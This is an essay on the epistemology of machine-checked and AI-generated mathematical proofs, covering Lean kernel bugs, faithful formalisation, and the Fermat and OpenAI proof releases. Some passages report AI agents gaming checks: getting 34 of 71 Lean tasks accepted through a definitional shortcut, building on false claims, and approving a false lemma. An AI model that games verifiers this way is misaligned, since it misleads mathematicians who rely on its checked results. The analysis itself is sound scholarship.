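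A program can behave differently from what its source code specifies for several reasons. One is the compiler, which translates the source code into instructions for the processor. In 1984 Ken Thompson, who co-created Unix, described how a compiler could secretly insert a back door whenever it compiled a login program, and insert the code that does this whenever it compiled a new version of itself. The culprit could then delete the incriminating lines from the compiler's source code. Anyone who read the source code of the compiler and the login program would find nothing wrong, but the back door would still be there. A compiler could in principle insert a hidden flaw into a proof checker in the same way. In the fault that Trail of Bits found, the compiled function also did something that its definition didn't allow, though nobody had intended it.

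Breitner's answer to this problem is con-ron. He used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, another programming language, and a verification tool to prove that the translation follows con-leche's algorithm. The two programs go through different compilers, which are unlikely to contain the same bug. Candle's developers addressed the problem more directly by building Candle on CakeML, a programming language whose compiler has been proved correct down to the instructions that the processor receives.

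A proof checker also depends on software that supports it while it runs, so a person could read every line of its kernel and still miss a fault in that software. The August repairs to Lean included a fix to a counter that tracks how many parts of the program are using a piece of data. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, the counter could overflow, and the program might then reuse memory that still held something it needed. Someone could have built on this to prove a contradiction. Lean's developers also replaced an old version of a library for arithmetic with very large numbers, because it gave wrong answers in rare cases.

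Finally, processors make mistakes. In 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, was adding up the reciprocals of twin primes, which are pairs of primes such as 11 and 13 that differ by 2. Soon after he added a computer with Intel's new Pentium processor to the machines doing the work, he noticed inconsistent results. After months of ruling out other causes, he found that the processor sometimes got divisions wrong. (Harrison later worked at Intel, where he used HOL Light to verify arithmetic of this kind.)

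Repeating a calculation helps with some hardware faults more than others. A cosmic ray can change a digit in a computer's memory, but it is extremely unlikely to change the same digit on the next run. Nicely, however, could have repeated his divisions on a hundred Pentiums of the same design and got the same wrong answers. This is another case of the shared flaw in the calculation above, and the remedy is again to use a different design, as Nicely did when he compared the Pentium with other machines.

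### Whether further checks supply the warrant

Fetzer's argument doesn't show that people know machine-checked theorems empirically. We can't prove how a brain will behave either, and Burge would count both the working brain and the working computer as enabling conditions. Fetzer's point leads to Tymoczko's conclusion only if we add that a person must have evidence that the computer worked.

Someone who sides with the Burge of 1998 can describe the events of summer 2026 without that claim. Suppose that a mathematician believed a theorem because Lean had accepted its proof, and then read about bug 14576. The news was a defeater, so she installed the repaired version and ran the proof again, and Lean accepted it. On this view, she can rely on the second run without arguing that the first was sound, just as the feverish student can recheck her proof when she is well without making her knowledge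 empirical. Tests, repairs and repeated runs remove reasons for doubt, but the warrant still comes from the calculation.

The reply doesn't cover a mathematician who skips the rerun because she has read that the repaired kernel still accepts all of Mathlib. Even on Burge's account, she then knows her theorem only empirically, if at all, like the listener who caught Professor Y lying.

Even the rerun deals only with the fault she has heard about. Between 22 July and 21 August 2026, Lean's developers released repairs for at least four soundness bugs in the kernel. Brossard quotes de Moura's comment on one of them: "This is going to keep happening." Someone who knew this had good reason to suspect that the latest version contained another fault, and installing it again wouldn't answer that suspicion. She could answer it by learning that several different checkers agree, or by learning how thoroughly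 people have searched the kernel for mistakes, but both are empirical evidence.

Con-leche's proof addresses the suspicion in another way, through reasoning. A person who worked through the whole proof would know a priori that the algorithm is sound if the set theory is consistent. Most people who rely on con-leche haven't done this. They believe the proof is correct because a kernel accepted it, so their trust in con-leche depends on their trust in the kernel. The proof is still useful to them, because the kernel only has to be right about this one proof, which anybody can check again with other programs.

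The reply also has trouble explaining why an extra check helps when nobody has raised a particular doubt. In the calculation with the shared flaw, the second checker reduces the chance of accepting a given false proof from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10,000. This seems similar to a second witness confirming a story, which we would normally call evidence. Burge could accept this, since he allows a belief to have both kinds of warrant. He could say that the first run gave her knowledge and the second made her more confident in what she already knew.

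This is plausible if the first run was enough for knowledge. It may well have been enough for an ordinary lemma, checked by a program with a long clean record. It probably wasn't enough for an AI-written proof of a famous conjecture, checked only by Lean's official kernel in August 2026, and the further checks would have had to supply part of the warrant. Doubts about hardware work in the same way. Nicely had no particular reason to suspect his processor until his sums stopped agreeing. Most people who run a checker on a laptop have no such reason, so Burge can say that they don't need evidence about the processor.

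## Whether the checked statement is the intended theorem

Even a faultless checker on a faultless processor would have accepted the proof of quadratic reciprocity that Jeremy Avigad, a logician at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in Isabelle with two students in about 2002. The law is about pairs of different odd primes. Either each prime is a square plus or minus a multiple of the other, or neither is, unless both leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. In that case, exactly one is. For 5 and 11, each is, because 5 = 4² − 11 and 11 = 1² + 2 × 5.

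Avigad (2019), in *Automated reasoning for the working mathematician*, recalls that Isabelle's library once had an incorrect definition of "prime", and that his team later showed that no integer satisfied it. The definition allowed a prime no divisors except 1 and itself, which works for positive whole numbers. But it was applied to all the integers, and −1 divides every integer, so even 7 didn't count as prime. Avigad fixed the definition by adding the condition `0 <= m`, which excluded negative divisors. Rasmussen's library file *HOL/NumberTheory/IntPrimes.thy* (2003) dates the fix to 21 February 2003.

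Until then the theorem was vacuously true, because no number could meet the definition of a prime. For p to be prime, −1 would have had to equal 1 or p, which is impossible. Someone could have used this to prove the theorem in two lines. Avigad and the students had formalised the real argument instead, so their proof still worked after the correction. The kernel had made no mistake, and other independent kernels would have given the same result.

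### Which mistakes a proof exposes

Pollack had already pointed out that no machine can check whether a formula means what people intend. Proving the formula does rule out some mistakes, though. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives an example from calculus, the extreme value theorem. It states that a continuous function f on a compact set K, such as an interval that includes both its endpoints, reaches a maximum. Here are three attempts to write this in Lean, put into words:

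- If K is not empty, there is an x in K such that f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in K.
- There is an x in K such that f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in K.
- If K is not empty, then for every y in K there is an x in K such that f(y) ≤ f(x).

Lean accepts all of them as meaningful statements, but only the top one is the intended theorem. The shortest one is false, because an empty set contains no x. The bottom one is true but trivial, because we can always choose x = y.

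Nobody can prove a false statement in a sound system, so a proof would show that we hadn't made the statement false by forgetting the empty set. Xena has a similar example, a version of Fermat's Last Theorem for natural numbers a, b and c. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this version can't be proved. But a proof doesn't rule out that a statement is true for a trivial reason, as the formal statement of quadratic reciprocity was in Isabelle.

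Failing to find a proof is a more ambiguous sign. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) describes AI agents that translated a logic textbook into Lean. One agent repeatedly failed to prove a theorem because an earlier definition contained a faulty rule, and it couldn't tell whether the proof was hard or the definition was wrong. Agents tended to work around such faults, building further results on a false claim, until human experts rewrote the statement and had everything after it proved again.

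A statement is also more likely to be trivially true when the system that writes the proof can choose the definitions. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, cite a study by Davide Paglieri and colleagues in which a group of AI agents got 34 of 71 Lean tasks accepted through a shortcut in a definition, without a real proof. Lean's list of axioms doesn't show such a shortcut, because the shortcut changes the meaning of the theorem and the proof is still valid, but a person can find it by reading. Gusev and Bernal Neira mention a formal proof in kinetic theory where a reviewer noticed that a supposedly broad class of functions contained only the function that is zero everywhere.

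### How much there is to read

Sometimes the mismatch is obvious to anyone who compares the code with the paper. Of the 290 theorems in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code, Buzzard counts about 38 whose code doesn't contain even a statement of the paper's main theorem. One of these papers presents a proof of Lech's conjecture, a problem in commutative algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Buzzard stresses that OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main theorems, and suspects that the company published before it had finished formalising them. Still, a reader who saw only that a paper came with checked code could easily have concluded that its main theorem had been checked, which would have been wrong for about one in eight of the 290.

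In other cases the comparison takes far more work than reading Gonthier's 230 lines about maps. Buzzard reports that a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions that aren't in Mathlib. The statement of Axiom's classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, spread across more than 900 files of an AI-generated library. They include the definitions of the sporadic groups, and as of November 2026 Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked those carefully.

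### The theorem and the argument for it

Mathematicians often want to know whether a particular proof works, not only whether the theorem is true. DeDeo and Duede (2026), in *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof*, imagine a theorem with a clumsy proof that people trust and an elegant new one they are unsure about. A formal proof of the theorem gives them no information about the elegant argument unless it follows that argument. DeDeo and Duede therefore require that a formal proof that is supposed to correspond to an informal one adequately *represent* the theorem and *track* the steps of the informal proof, though it may reorder them or break them into smaller ones.

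They illustrate tracking with a flawed proof that there is no largest prime:

1. Assume that there is a largest prime, N.
2. Let M be the product of all the whole numbers up to N, plus one.
3. M isn't divisible by any number from 2 to N.
4. So M is prime.
5. M is larger than N, which is a contradiction.

DeDeo and Duede object to line 4 because a number with no divisors from 2 to N can still be a product of larger primes. If N is 5, for example, M is 121, which is 11 × 11. There are correct proofs of the theorem in Lean, but citing one of them would not fix the error in this argument.

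Line 4 is less clearly a mistake than they suggest. According to line 1, no primes are larger than N, so M can't be a product of larger primes, and within the argument it does follow that M is prime. A sympathetic reader will think that the writer left out a sentence, and that a formal proof supplying it would track the written proof. A strict reader will think that the writer reasoned badly and was lucky, and that the formal proof would correct the written one. So people can disagree about whether a formal proof follows an informal one, even for five lines of school mathematics.

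According to DeDeo and Duede, people establish both representation and tracking by "quasi-empirical" means. They check definitions by *stress-testing* them on cases where the right answer is known. To find out whether a formal proof tracks an informal one, they can look for shared structure, such as a line of code that defines the same number M. They can also trace the code's history to see whether someone wrote a particular line because of a particular sentence in the informal proof, or check whether one proof explains the other, for instance by filling a gap in it. Any of these signs can mislead, but they can fail independently, so they are more convincing together. DeDeo and Duede conclude that whether a formal proof corresponds to a particular informal one is "in the end, an empirical question".

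This is convincing for tracking, at least where the evidence is about who wrote which line and why. But someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true doesn't need tracking, just the right statement and any valid proof of it. People who formalise a proof by hand also tend to turn questions about tracking into questions about representation. For example, the paper with the proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, a result about adding sets of numbers, contains 17 labelled theorems and lemmas, while its Lean version has at least 910 declarations, each with its own statement. Reading such a statement is usually easier than following what the tactics did to prove it.

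### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

In September 2026, OpenAI published a written proof, together with a Lean version, that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the two and found that the Lean proof differs from the written one in at least two places.

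One of them is Lemma 8.6, which concerns an equation Nφ = F on a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Here N takes the derivative of φ in a certain slanting direction. We know F and want to bound φ and its derivatives up to order m. The written proof needs bounds on the derivatives of F only up to order m + 4, while the Lean proof needs them up to order m + 5.

The difference comes from an infinite sum. Both arguments break F into waves, one for each point k of a grid in the plane, with faster waves at points further from the centre. Solving the equation can enlarge a wave by a factor of about 1 + |k|, and each extra derivative of F that we control lets us divide by about the same factor. With four extra derivatives, the terms of the sum shrink like 1/(1 + |k|)³, and with five they shrink like 1/(1 + |k|)⁴. On such a grid, any power above 2 makes the sum finite, so four derivatives should be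 enough and the written estimate looks reasonable. The Lean code proves a weaker estimate that requires five. This is still enough for the Lean proof, because F has derivatives of every order.

The other mismatch is in how OpenAI bounds the effect of pressure when showing that two solutions are the same. The written bound depends on one measure of the size of the difference between their velocities. The Lean bound also depends on how sharply that difference varies from place to place, because the Lean proof uses different inequalities. Bastounis and his co-authors find the two bounds hard to compare.

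These mismatches show that Lean's check doesn't support the two written estimates as OpenAI published them, but they don't show that either estimate is wrong. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they explicitly make no claim about whether the written proof is correct. They conclude that the written proof needs the same peer review as any other.

They also give a much simpler example of why this matters. A user asked ChatGPT to translate into Lean a proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The claim is true, because the expression equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). But the user's proof used the wrong factorisation, (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 when x is 0. ChatGPT found the right one and returned a correct Lean proof. Anyone who took this as confirmation of the user's proof would have been misled, even though the check worked correctly.

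Bastounis and colleagues go further and argue that translating mathematics faithfully is harder than the halting problem, which is to tell whether an arbitrary program will ever stop and which no program can solve. Suppose that a textbook defines n as the smallest number for which some polynomial equation has no solution, sets r = 1/(n + 1), and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. If the equation has a solution for every number, neither n nor r exists. Lean's library gives the smallest element of an empty set of natural numbers as 0, so a careless translation makes r equal to 1, and Lean accepts the remark. No program can tell in every case whether n exists, but a careful translator could add the assumption that it does to the Lean statement. The argument also rules out only a translator that never fails on any text, and a human probably couldn't meet that standard either.

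Practical experience is better evidence that faithful translation is difficult. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 checked declarations. Meta reported in its paper that the system had formalised 56% of the target statements in one of the books. Jack McCarthy, who looked through them, couldn't find any without a fatal error. Meta had tried to test whether the translations were faithful, but left most of the testing to other AI systems.

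### Reflection on a concept or evidence about a community

When a person decides that a formal definition is right, we can describe what she does in two ways, and whether her warrant counts as a priori or empirical depends on which description we use.

She may be reflecting on a concept. Anyone who understands what a prime is can see, without asking anybody, that −1 shouldn't disqualify 7. Reflection also reveals the mistake about 0 in Fermat's Last Theorem. She had to learn the word "prime" and Lean's notation from experience, but that experience is only an enabling condition, so on this view her warrant is a priori.

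Or she may be finding out what a community means by a word. Mathematicians could have used "prime" differently, and some did. Christian Goldbach counted 1 as a prime in 1742, so the mistake Nora corrected in her program would not have been a mistake for him. What mathematicians mean by the word now is a fact about people, which we learn by reading and listening to them. On this view her warrant is empirical.

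Stress-testing gives inductive rather than empirical support for a definition, although it looks like the best case for the empirical view. Sidharth Hariharan, one of the leaders of a project to formalise a theorem about packing spheres in eight dimensions, told DeDeo and Duede that such testing is "certainly not foolproof" and that some mistakes come to light only when people try something very strange. Someone testing the old definition in Isabelle could have tried to prove that 7 is prime, and would soon have found a proof that it isn't. That proof is mathematics, and her judgement that 7 ought to be prime comes from understanding the concept. A definition that passes twenty such tests may still be wrong, so her conclusion is uncertain, but it doesn't depend on observation. Someone who confirms Goldbach's conjecture for twenty even numbers in her head also has inductive support for it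 without having observed anything.

DeDeo and Duede therefore move too quickly from "inductive" to "empirical", at least on the definition of "empirical" used here. Another of Hariharan's remarks, that careful design and clever testing "usually catch bugs", gives them a better argument. If a person trusts a definition because definitions that pass such tests have usually turned out to be right, that person is relying on a track record.

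One of Paul Erdős's problems shows how closely the two activities can be connected. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a collection of open problems in Lean, reports that several attempts to formalise Erdős Problem 978 led people to correct the original wording. The question was whether a polynomial f of degree k has infinitely many values that are not divisible by the (k − 2)th power of any prime. If k is 3, this power is the prime itself, so only the values 1 and −1 would qualify, and a cubic polynomial takes each of them at most three times. The corrected version requires k to be greater than 3, among other conditions. Looking up the original wording wouldn't have revealed the mistake, because the wording itself was wrong. The formalisers had to work out that the question was trivial in some cases, but they also made a very safe assumption about a person, that Erdős hadn't meant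 to ask a trivial question.

I think both views are right, but about different beliefs. Someone who reads the formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem may believe that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3, and also that this is what Fermat wrote in his margin. The belief about Fermat is historical. She needs it to announce that someone has proved Fermat's Last Theorem, but it isn't among her reasons for believing the claim about numbers. For that claim she only has to understand the formula. So if she reads the statement and its definitions herself, judging what they mean needn't add anything empirical to her warrant for the claim about numbers.

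Hardly anyone is in that position with the classification of finite simple groups. Buzzard thinks by far the strongest evidence that Axiom's statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. This argument is reasonable, although it sounds circular. If the definition of one sporadic group were wrong, the real group would probably be missing from the theorem's list, so the statement would be false and nobody could prove it. The argument doesn't work for every mistake. If a definition accidentally included too many groups, or if the definition of "simple" excluded some groups it should cover, the statement could be easier to prove than the real theorem. How strongly the proof supports the definitions therefore depends on what kinds of mistakes AI systems tend to make, and on whether the agents could adjust the definitions until the proof worked. Both are empirical questions. A group theorist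 who worked through all 5,600 lines would no longer need the argument.

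## Proofs written by AI systems

Nora can explain how her program looks for pairs of primes, but nobody can explain in the same way how Claude arrives at a step in a proof, because its output depends on a vast number of settings that a training process adjusted and no person chose. Duede and Davey think this matters a great deal if people accept a theorem based only on the system's output, but not if a suitable program has checked the proof.

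### A neural network that sorts graphs

Duede and Davey's idea of a transparent program comes partly from the philosopher Kathleen Creel. Users have to understand the procedure the program follows, and they have to be able to read the code and see how it carries out that procedure. Duede and Davey think Appel and Haken met both conditions, since they could in principle have said at any moment which case the machine was on and what it was doing with it. The program was therefore doing their reasoning for them, and on Burge's 1998 view its output could give them a priori knowledge. (Duede and Davey describe the program as colouring 1,834 graphs, not as testing configurations, but the argument works just as well either way.)

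Suppose that a mathematician trains a neural network to sort graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines, into those that need at most four colours and those that need more. After it sorts a new batch without a mistake, she gives it the 1,834 graphs she is interested in, and it classifies all of them as needing at most four. She understands how the training works and can print out every number in the trained network, but she can't explain how it evaluates a graph. So she can't treat its answer as her own reasoning done by a machine. Duede and Davey conclude that she has only inductive support for the answer, since she is inferring that the network is probably right now from the fact that it has been right so far.

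If she can check the network's answer herself, she can know it a priori. Duede and Davey's real example is from 2023, when researchers used a language model to look for a large *cap set*. In eight dimensions, this is a collection of lists of eight digits, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different lists add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. The largest collection known before then had 496 lists, and the model wrote a program that produced one with 512. Duede and Davey say that a mathematician can easily check this, and so know a priori that such a set exists. The check is a little harder than they suggest. For any two lists, exactly one other list completes a forbidden trio, so a direct check has to go through 130,816 pairs. Most people would use another program for that, although they could see how that program works.

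The demand for transparency is hard to reconcile with Burge's treatment of memory. People don't know how their own memory stores a lemma, so by Creel's conditions memory is about as opaque as a neural network. Duede and Davey still let people rely on it. They could reply that memory is already part of a person's reasoning, whereas a machine's work counts as part of it only if the machine does what the person would do. I find this reasonable, but it changes the role of transparency. If a network happened to have learned exactly the procedure that Appel and Haken used, its run would be the same piece of reasoning as theirs, and transparency would only let people recognise this.

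### A proof on a hard drive

Next, Duede and Davey imagine that a language model announces a theorem and stores a proof of it on a hard drive. The proof is far too long for anyone to read, but it is in a formal language. A mathematician writes a transparent checker that goes through it as she would, so that at any point she could say something like "it is now on inference 15,435, which should be a case of modus ponens". The checker finds no errors. The argument continues:

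1. Because the checker is transparent, its run is the mathematician's own reasoning, done by a machine.
2. This reasoning establishes that there is a correct proof of the theorem.
3. If there is a correct proof of the theorem, the theorem is true.
4. So she knows the theorem a priori, although she understands neither the model nor the proof.

If the model only claims to have a proof and can't store one, she is back to inductive support.

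She doesn't need any belief about what is on a particular drive, even though line 2 seems to be about that and so may look empirical. Suppose a cosmic ray changed a few characters of the file just before the checker read it. If the checker still accepts the result and works correctly, what it read was still a proof of the theorem. For the same reason, she doesn't need to believe that the language model is reliable or was trying to help, as she would if she were taking its word. Line 3 depends on the axioms and on what the formal statement means, as it does for a formal proof that a person wrote.

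Line 1 is much harder to defend because it assumes Burge's view that a machine's run can count as reasoning, which Tymoczko would reject. It also assumes that people have transparent checkers.

### Whether real checkers are transparent, and to whom

Lean's kernel has public rules and only a few thousand lines of code, which a person can read, so it appears to qualify. But it contained the fault behind the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture for years, even though the people who wrote it understood the rules and could read the code. Breitner attributes such mistakes to "some hairy bookkeeping" in the part of the program that handles self-referring definitions.

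If transparency requires people to be right about what the code does, that part of the kernel wasn't transparent, and nobody could tell. If it requires only a good general understanding, a transparent program can fail to do our reasoning. Duede and Davey would probably accept this, because they think evidence of an error can defeat the warrant. But then calling a checker transparent doesn't yet give a reason to think that it works.

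The compiler raises a different problem, because Creel's conditions concern the code that people read, and the processor runs a translation that hardly anybody looks at. Duede and Davey allow for this by saying that people may trust a transparent program when it runs, even though they can't follow the run. Burge and Tymoczko would disagree about the compiler as they do about the machine, and an AI author doesn't change that dispute.

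A program can also be transparent to some people and opaque to others. Most mathematicians who use Lean have never read its kernel, and many couldn't. For them, the kernel is about as opaque as the language model that wrote the proof. They do know that other people understand the kernel, which nobody can say of the model, but they know this by testimony. So even if Duede and Davey are right, their argument establishes a priori knowledge only for the few people who understand a checker well, and everyone else depends on those few.

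Duede and Davey could also have claimed that a checker needn't be transparent itself if a transparent checker has accepted a proof that it is correct. Claude wrote con-leche, but nobody has to understand Claude, or even con-leche's code, to use it this way, as long as the checking ultimately rests on one transparent program.

### A language model as a colleague

Duede and Davey think of the computer as an extension of the user's mind. A language model can seem more like a colleague, since it answers in sentences and gives reasons. A colleague's brain is opaque too, yet in 1993 Burge thought people could learn theorems from colleagues a priori, because he took intelligible speech to be a sign of a rational source.

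Some of what language models write looks like reasoning. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* includes long excerpts from what Claude wrote while working on the proof. In one of them, Claude needs to know how many terms are in a sum that equals 5/12, where each term is 1 divided by a whole number. It first answers 1, then notices that 5/12 is not 1 divided by a whole number. It writes that it will trust another Claude agent, which had said 2, and finally recalls a fact that confirms this. (The sum is 1/4 + 1/6.) A student who worked like this would be both reasoning and relying on testimony.

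But fluent mathematical text is a weaker sign of good reasons when a language model writes it, because training makes a model good at producing such text whether or not the argument works. On the last day of the same project, a Claude agent reviewing other agents' statements approved a false lemma. By its own later account, it had relied on an argument for a case it should have computed. Another agent found a counterexample before anyone had tried to prove the lemma.

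Human referees make mistakes like this too, so the example doesn't rule out that Claude is a rational source, but it does show why people shouldn't accept a model's theorems by default. On Burge's view, someone who knows about such mistakes has a reason for doubt, and she loses her default right to believe the model until she can answer it. Whether a language model is a rational source also matters less than it once did, since Burge came to think that even knowledge from human testimony is slightly empirical.

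### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem resembles the proof stored on a hard drive that Duede and Davey imagined. On 7 August 2026, a team of Claude agents began work on Prove2Me, a platform from Tianyi Peng's research group at Columbia University. The only Lean code people wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. According to Anthropic, their only other mathematical input was occasional instructions from Peng, such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority".

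The agents followed the route that Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor had found in the 1990s. In outline, for a prime p of at least 5:

1. Suppose that aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ for some positive whole numbers a, b and c. These numbers define a certain cubic curve, the Frey curve.
2. By Wiles's argument, the curve is *modular*, which means that it corresponds to a highly symmetric function called a modular form.
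3. By a theorem of Kenneth Ribet, there must then be a modular form of an especially simple kind, known as weight 2 and level 2.
4. There are no such forms, so there are no such numbers a, b and c.

Each of these lines depends on much other mathematics. The finished proof has 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 smaller lemmas, in about 13 million lines.

On the evening of 17 August, Prove2Me marked the theorem as proved, but this wasn't yet a check of the whole proof. The platform checks each theorem separately and assumes the other theorems its proof uses. If the proof of theorem A used theorem B and the proof of B used A, both would pass even though neither theorem had been proved. Half an hour after this, a Claude agent told the project's readers that the honest description was "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check".

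The next morning Anthropic's team recompiled every theorem from source, and a day later it built them all into a single Lean project, which can't contain a circle of this kind. The build would also have failed if the final theorem had depended on anything beyond Lean's three standard axioms. Then a tool called comparator confirmed that the proof established the intended statement and ran everything through Lean's kernel again. The separate checker nanoda, with small changes to make it faster, also accepted the proof.

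Anthropic also asked Buzzard to look at the code. According to Xena, his own computer ran out of memory, and he told the company he couldn't make any claims until he had seen the code compile. Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and about 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled there. Someone in his position has to trust Lean and trust that the borrowed machine ran it properly, but doesn't have to trust Claude or Anthropic's report of its own checks.

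The statement here is easy to understand because it involves only whole numbers, powers and "greater than 2", but the proof is hard to read. When Anthropic asked Claude to compare its work with Buzzard's project, Claude listed "Not readable as mathematics" among the drawbacks. The proof has no comments, and about two in five of the theorem statements in its files repeat a statement from another file word for word. If Duede and Davey are right, a person can know from this proof that the theorem is true while learning almost nothing about why.

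Few people believe the theorem because of Claude's version, though. As Avigad and colleagues point out, nobody seriously doubted the theorem beforehand. The project is therefore a little like Nora's test of her program on the even numbers up to 50, where she already knew the answers. It is empirical evidence that AI systems can write a very long proof that independent checkers accept. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that experts concluded the formalisation had worked, and that by 9 November Anthropic's researchers could do the same job in 30 hours.

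Rechecking such a proof can still take a lot of work. Moving it from Lean 4.30, which had the fault behind the Collatz disproof, to Lean 4.33 required changing 7,620 of its 29,511 proof files. A full build takes almost six hours on 96 cores. A mathematician who wants to recheck the proof after hearing of a new fault in Lean may have to depend on someone with a larger computer.

### OpenAI's October release

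Many AI proofs have had no formal check. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by one of its unreleased models. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372 open problems behind these papers, and *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) uses the same number. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) reports "more than 350" findings. These lower figures are counts of problems or results, so they don't conflict with the 722 papers, which average almost two per problem.

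Estimates of how many of the papers have formal proofs also differ. Xena reports that around 45% come with some Lean code, Leech and colleagues report that 42% have a complete Lean proof, and Quanta Magazine reports formal proofs for about a third of the results. These figures probably differ partly because some of the code leaves out the main theorem. Subtracting the 38 or so theorems whose code doesn't state the main result from Buzzard's count of 290 with Lean code leaves about 252, or 35% of 722. The totals may also have changed over time, since OpenAI promised in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* to add more formal proofs as it obtained them.

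One of the formalised results shows that no zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part above 7/8. The Riemann hypothesis requires a real part of 1/2 for all zeros except the trivial ones. The paper is 199 pages long, but Leech and colleagues report that the theorem's Lean statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's definition of the function. Someone who accepts this theorem is in much the same position as someone who relies on the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, except that this theorem had no accepted human proof.

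Another paper settles whether an algorithm could tell, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. The 62-page paper depends on two other new results from the same release, which nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote about it four days later. A mathematician who works through the paper therefore knows a priori only that its conclusion holds if those two results do. To know the conclusion itself, she has to read two more papers or trust the model about them.

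OpenAI withdrew three papers without Lean code over a sign error. If 55% of the 722 papers had no Lean code, the three were less than 1% of about 400. By 10 October the company had also repaired 14 papers, though Leech and colleagues consider this normal for research mathematics.

But this record includes only the errors people have found, and Avigad and colleagues describe most of the write-ups as "impenetrable". If mathematicians had read only 40 of the 400 papers closely enough to notice a sign error, three failures would mean a rate of 7.5%. Someone who believes an unchecked result because OpenAI's model is usually right has an empirical warrant, which may be much weaker than the small number of withdrawals suggests. About a fifth of the results are counterexamples, and some of these may be easy to check directly, as the divisor 101 was.

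### Prime numbers that pass a random test

Long before language models, mathematicians could get strong evidence for a theorem without a proof. Michael Rabin published a randomised test for prime numbers in 1980, building on earlier work by Gary Miller. To test an odd number n, we write n − 1 as 2ˢd, where d is odd. We choose a random whole number a from 1 to n − 1 and find the remainder when we divide aᵈ by n. We then square each remainder and divide by n to get the next, until we have s remainders, including the first. The number n passes if the first remainder is 1 or any remainder is n − 1.

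For example, take n = 25. Since 24 = 2³ × 3, we need the remainders of a³, a⁶ and a¹².

- If a is 2, the remainders are 8, 14 and 21. None of them is 24 and the first isn't 1, so 25 fails and can't be prime.
- If a is 7, the remainders are 18, 24 and 1. So 25 passes, although it isn't prime.

A prime passes for every value of a, but an odd composite number passes for at most a quarter of the possible values. For example, 25 passes for only four of its 24 values (1, 7, 18 and 24). If we choose a new random value in each of k rounds, the chance that an odd composite number passes them all is at most 4⁻ᵏ, which is less than one in a million for ten rounds.

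The chance that a number which has passed is composite differs from this bound, because it also depends on how rare primes are. Only about one in 1,150 odd numbers with 1,000 digits is prime. If we pick such a number at random and it passes ten rounds, the chance that it is composite is at most about 0.1%. After twenty rounds, the chance is at most about one in a billion.

The philosopher Don Fallis argued in *The Epistemic Status of Probabilistic Proof* (1997) that mathematicians have no good epistemic reason to reject probabilistic proofs while accepting ordinary ones. They can't object that a probabilistic test might be wrong, because long published proofs are wrong more often. Easwaran replied in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability* (2009) that probabilistic proofs aren't transferable, because experts have to trust whoever ran the test. Suppose somebody reports that 25 passed a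 primality test for the values 7, 18 and 24. The calculations are correct, but 25 isn't prime. Such calculations are good evidence only if the values were chosen at random, and a reader can't learn that by checking them.

I think Fallis is right about how confident people may be, but Easwaran has explained why mathematicians want something else. Easwaran's point also affects whether the knowledge is a priori. When Nora relies on her program, Burge can say that its reliability isn't one of her reasons. He would find it much harder to say this about randomness, because the calculations make it likely that n is prime only if the values are random. Even someone who runs the test herself needs to believe that her random values had no unlucky connection with n, which is a belief about how her computer or dice produced them.

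Fallis's argument also doesn't carry over to a language model's unchecked papers. The 4⁻ᵏ bound on the primality test's error is a theorem, whereas people have to estimate a model's error rate from its past work. The test's rounds are independent because each uses fresh random values, but a model that makes a sign error may repeat it when asked to check the paper.

According to Leech and colleagues, the October result on the zeta function makes some algorithms of this kind deterministic. A program can then try a fixed list of values, and any number that passes for all of them is certainly prime. A person who uses such a test no longer needs a premise about chance, but she does need the theorem about the zeta function, which she will probably believe because Lean accepted it.

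### Derivations in physics

Duede and Davey end by asking whether checkers could also turn the output of opaque systems into scientific knowledge outside mathematics. Checkers can help with the mathematical part. Lean could check a proof that if a stone accelerates at 9.8 metres per second squared from rest, it falls 20 metres in about 2.02 seconds. A person could know this conditional a priori. But to conclude anything about a particular stone, she has to know its acceleration and that air resistance is small, which people learn by measuring. The conclusion is empirical because those premises are, however carefully a program checks the steps.

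The same is true of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, which shows that certain equations can produce infinite speeds. This doesn't mean that water can reach them, because the equations treat a fluid as continuous and water consists of molecules.

### Provers that look for faults

Under Duede and Davey's argument, people can ignore how an AI system found its proof, which is safe if the checker never makes a mistake. If the checker has faults, its reliability depends on which false proofs it receives, and that depends on what the AI system does.

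Suppose that half of all submitted proofs are false, that the checker accepts every correct one, and that it accepts a false one with probability f. The chance that an accepted proof is false is then

0.5f / (0.5f + 0.5) = f / (1 + f).

If f is one in a million, the chance that an accepted proof is false is also about one in a million. If f rises to 1%, that chance rises to about 1%, which is about 10,000 times as high.

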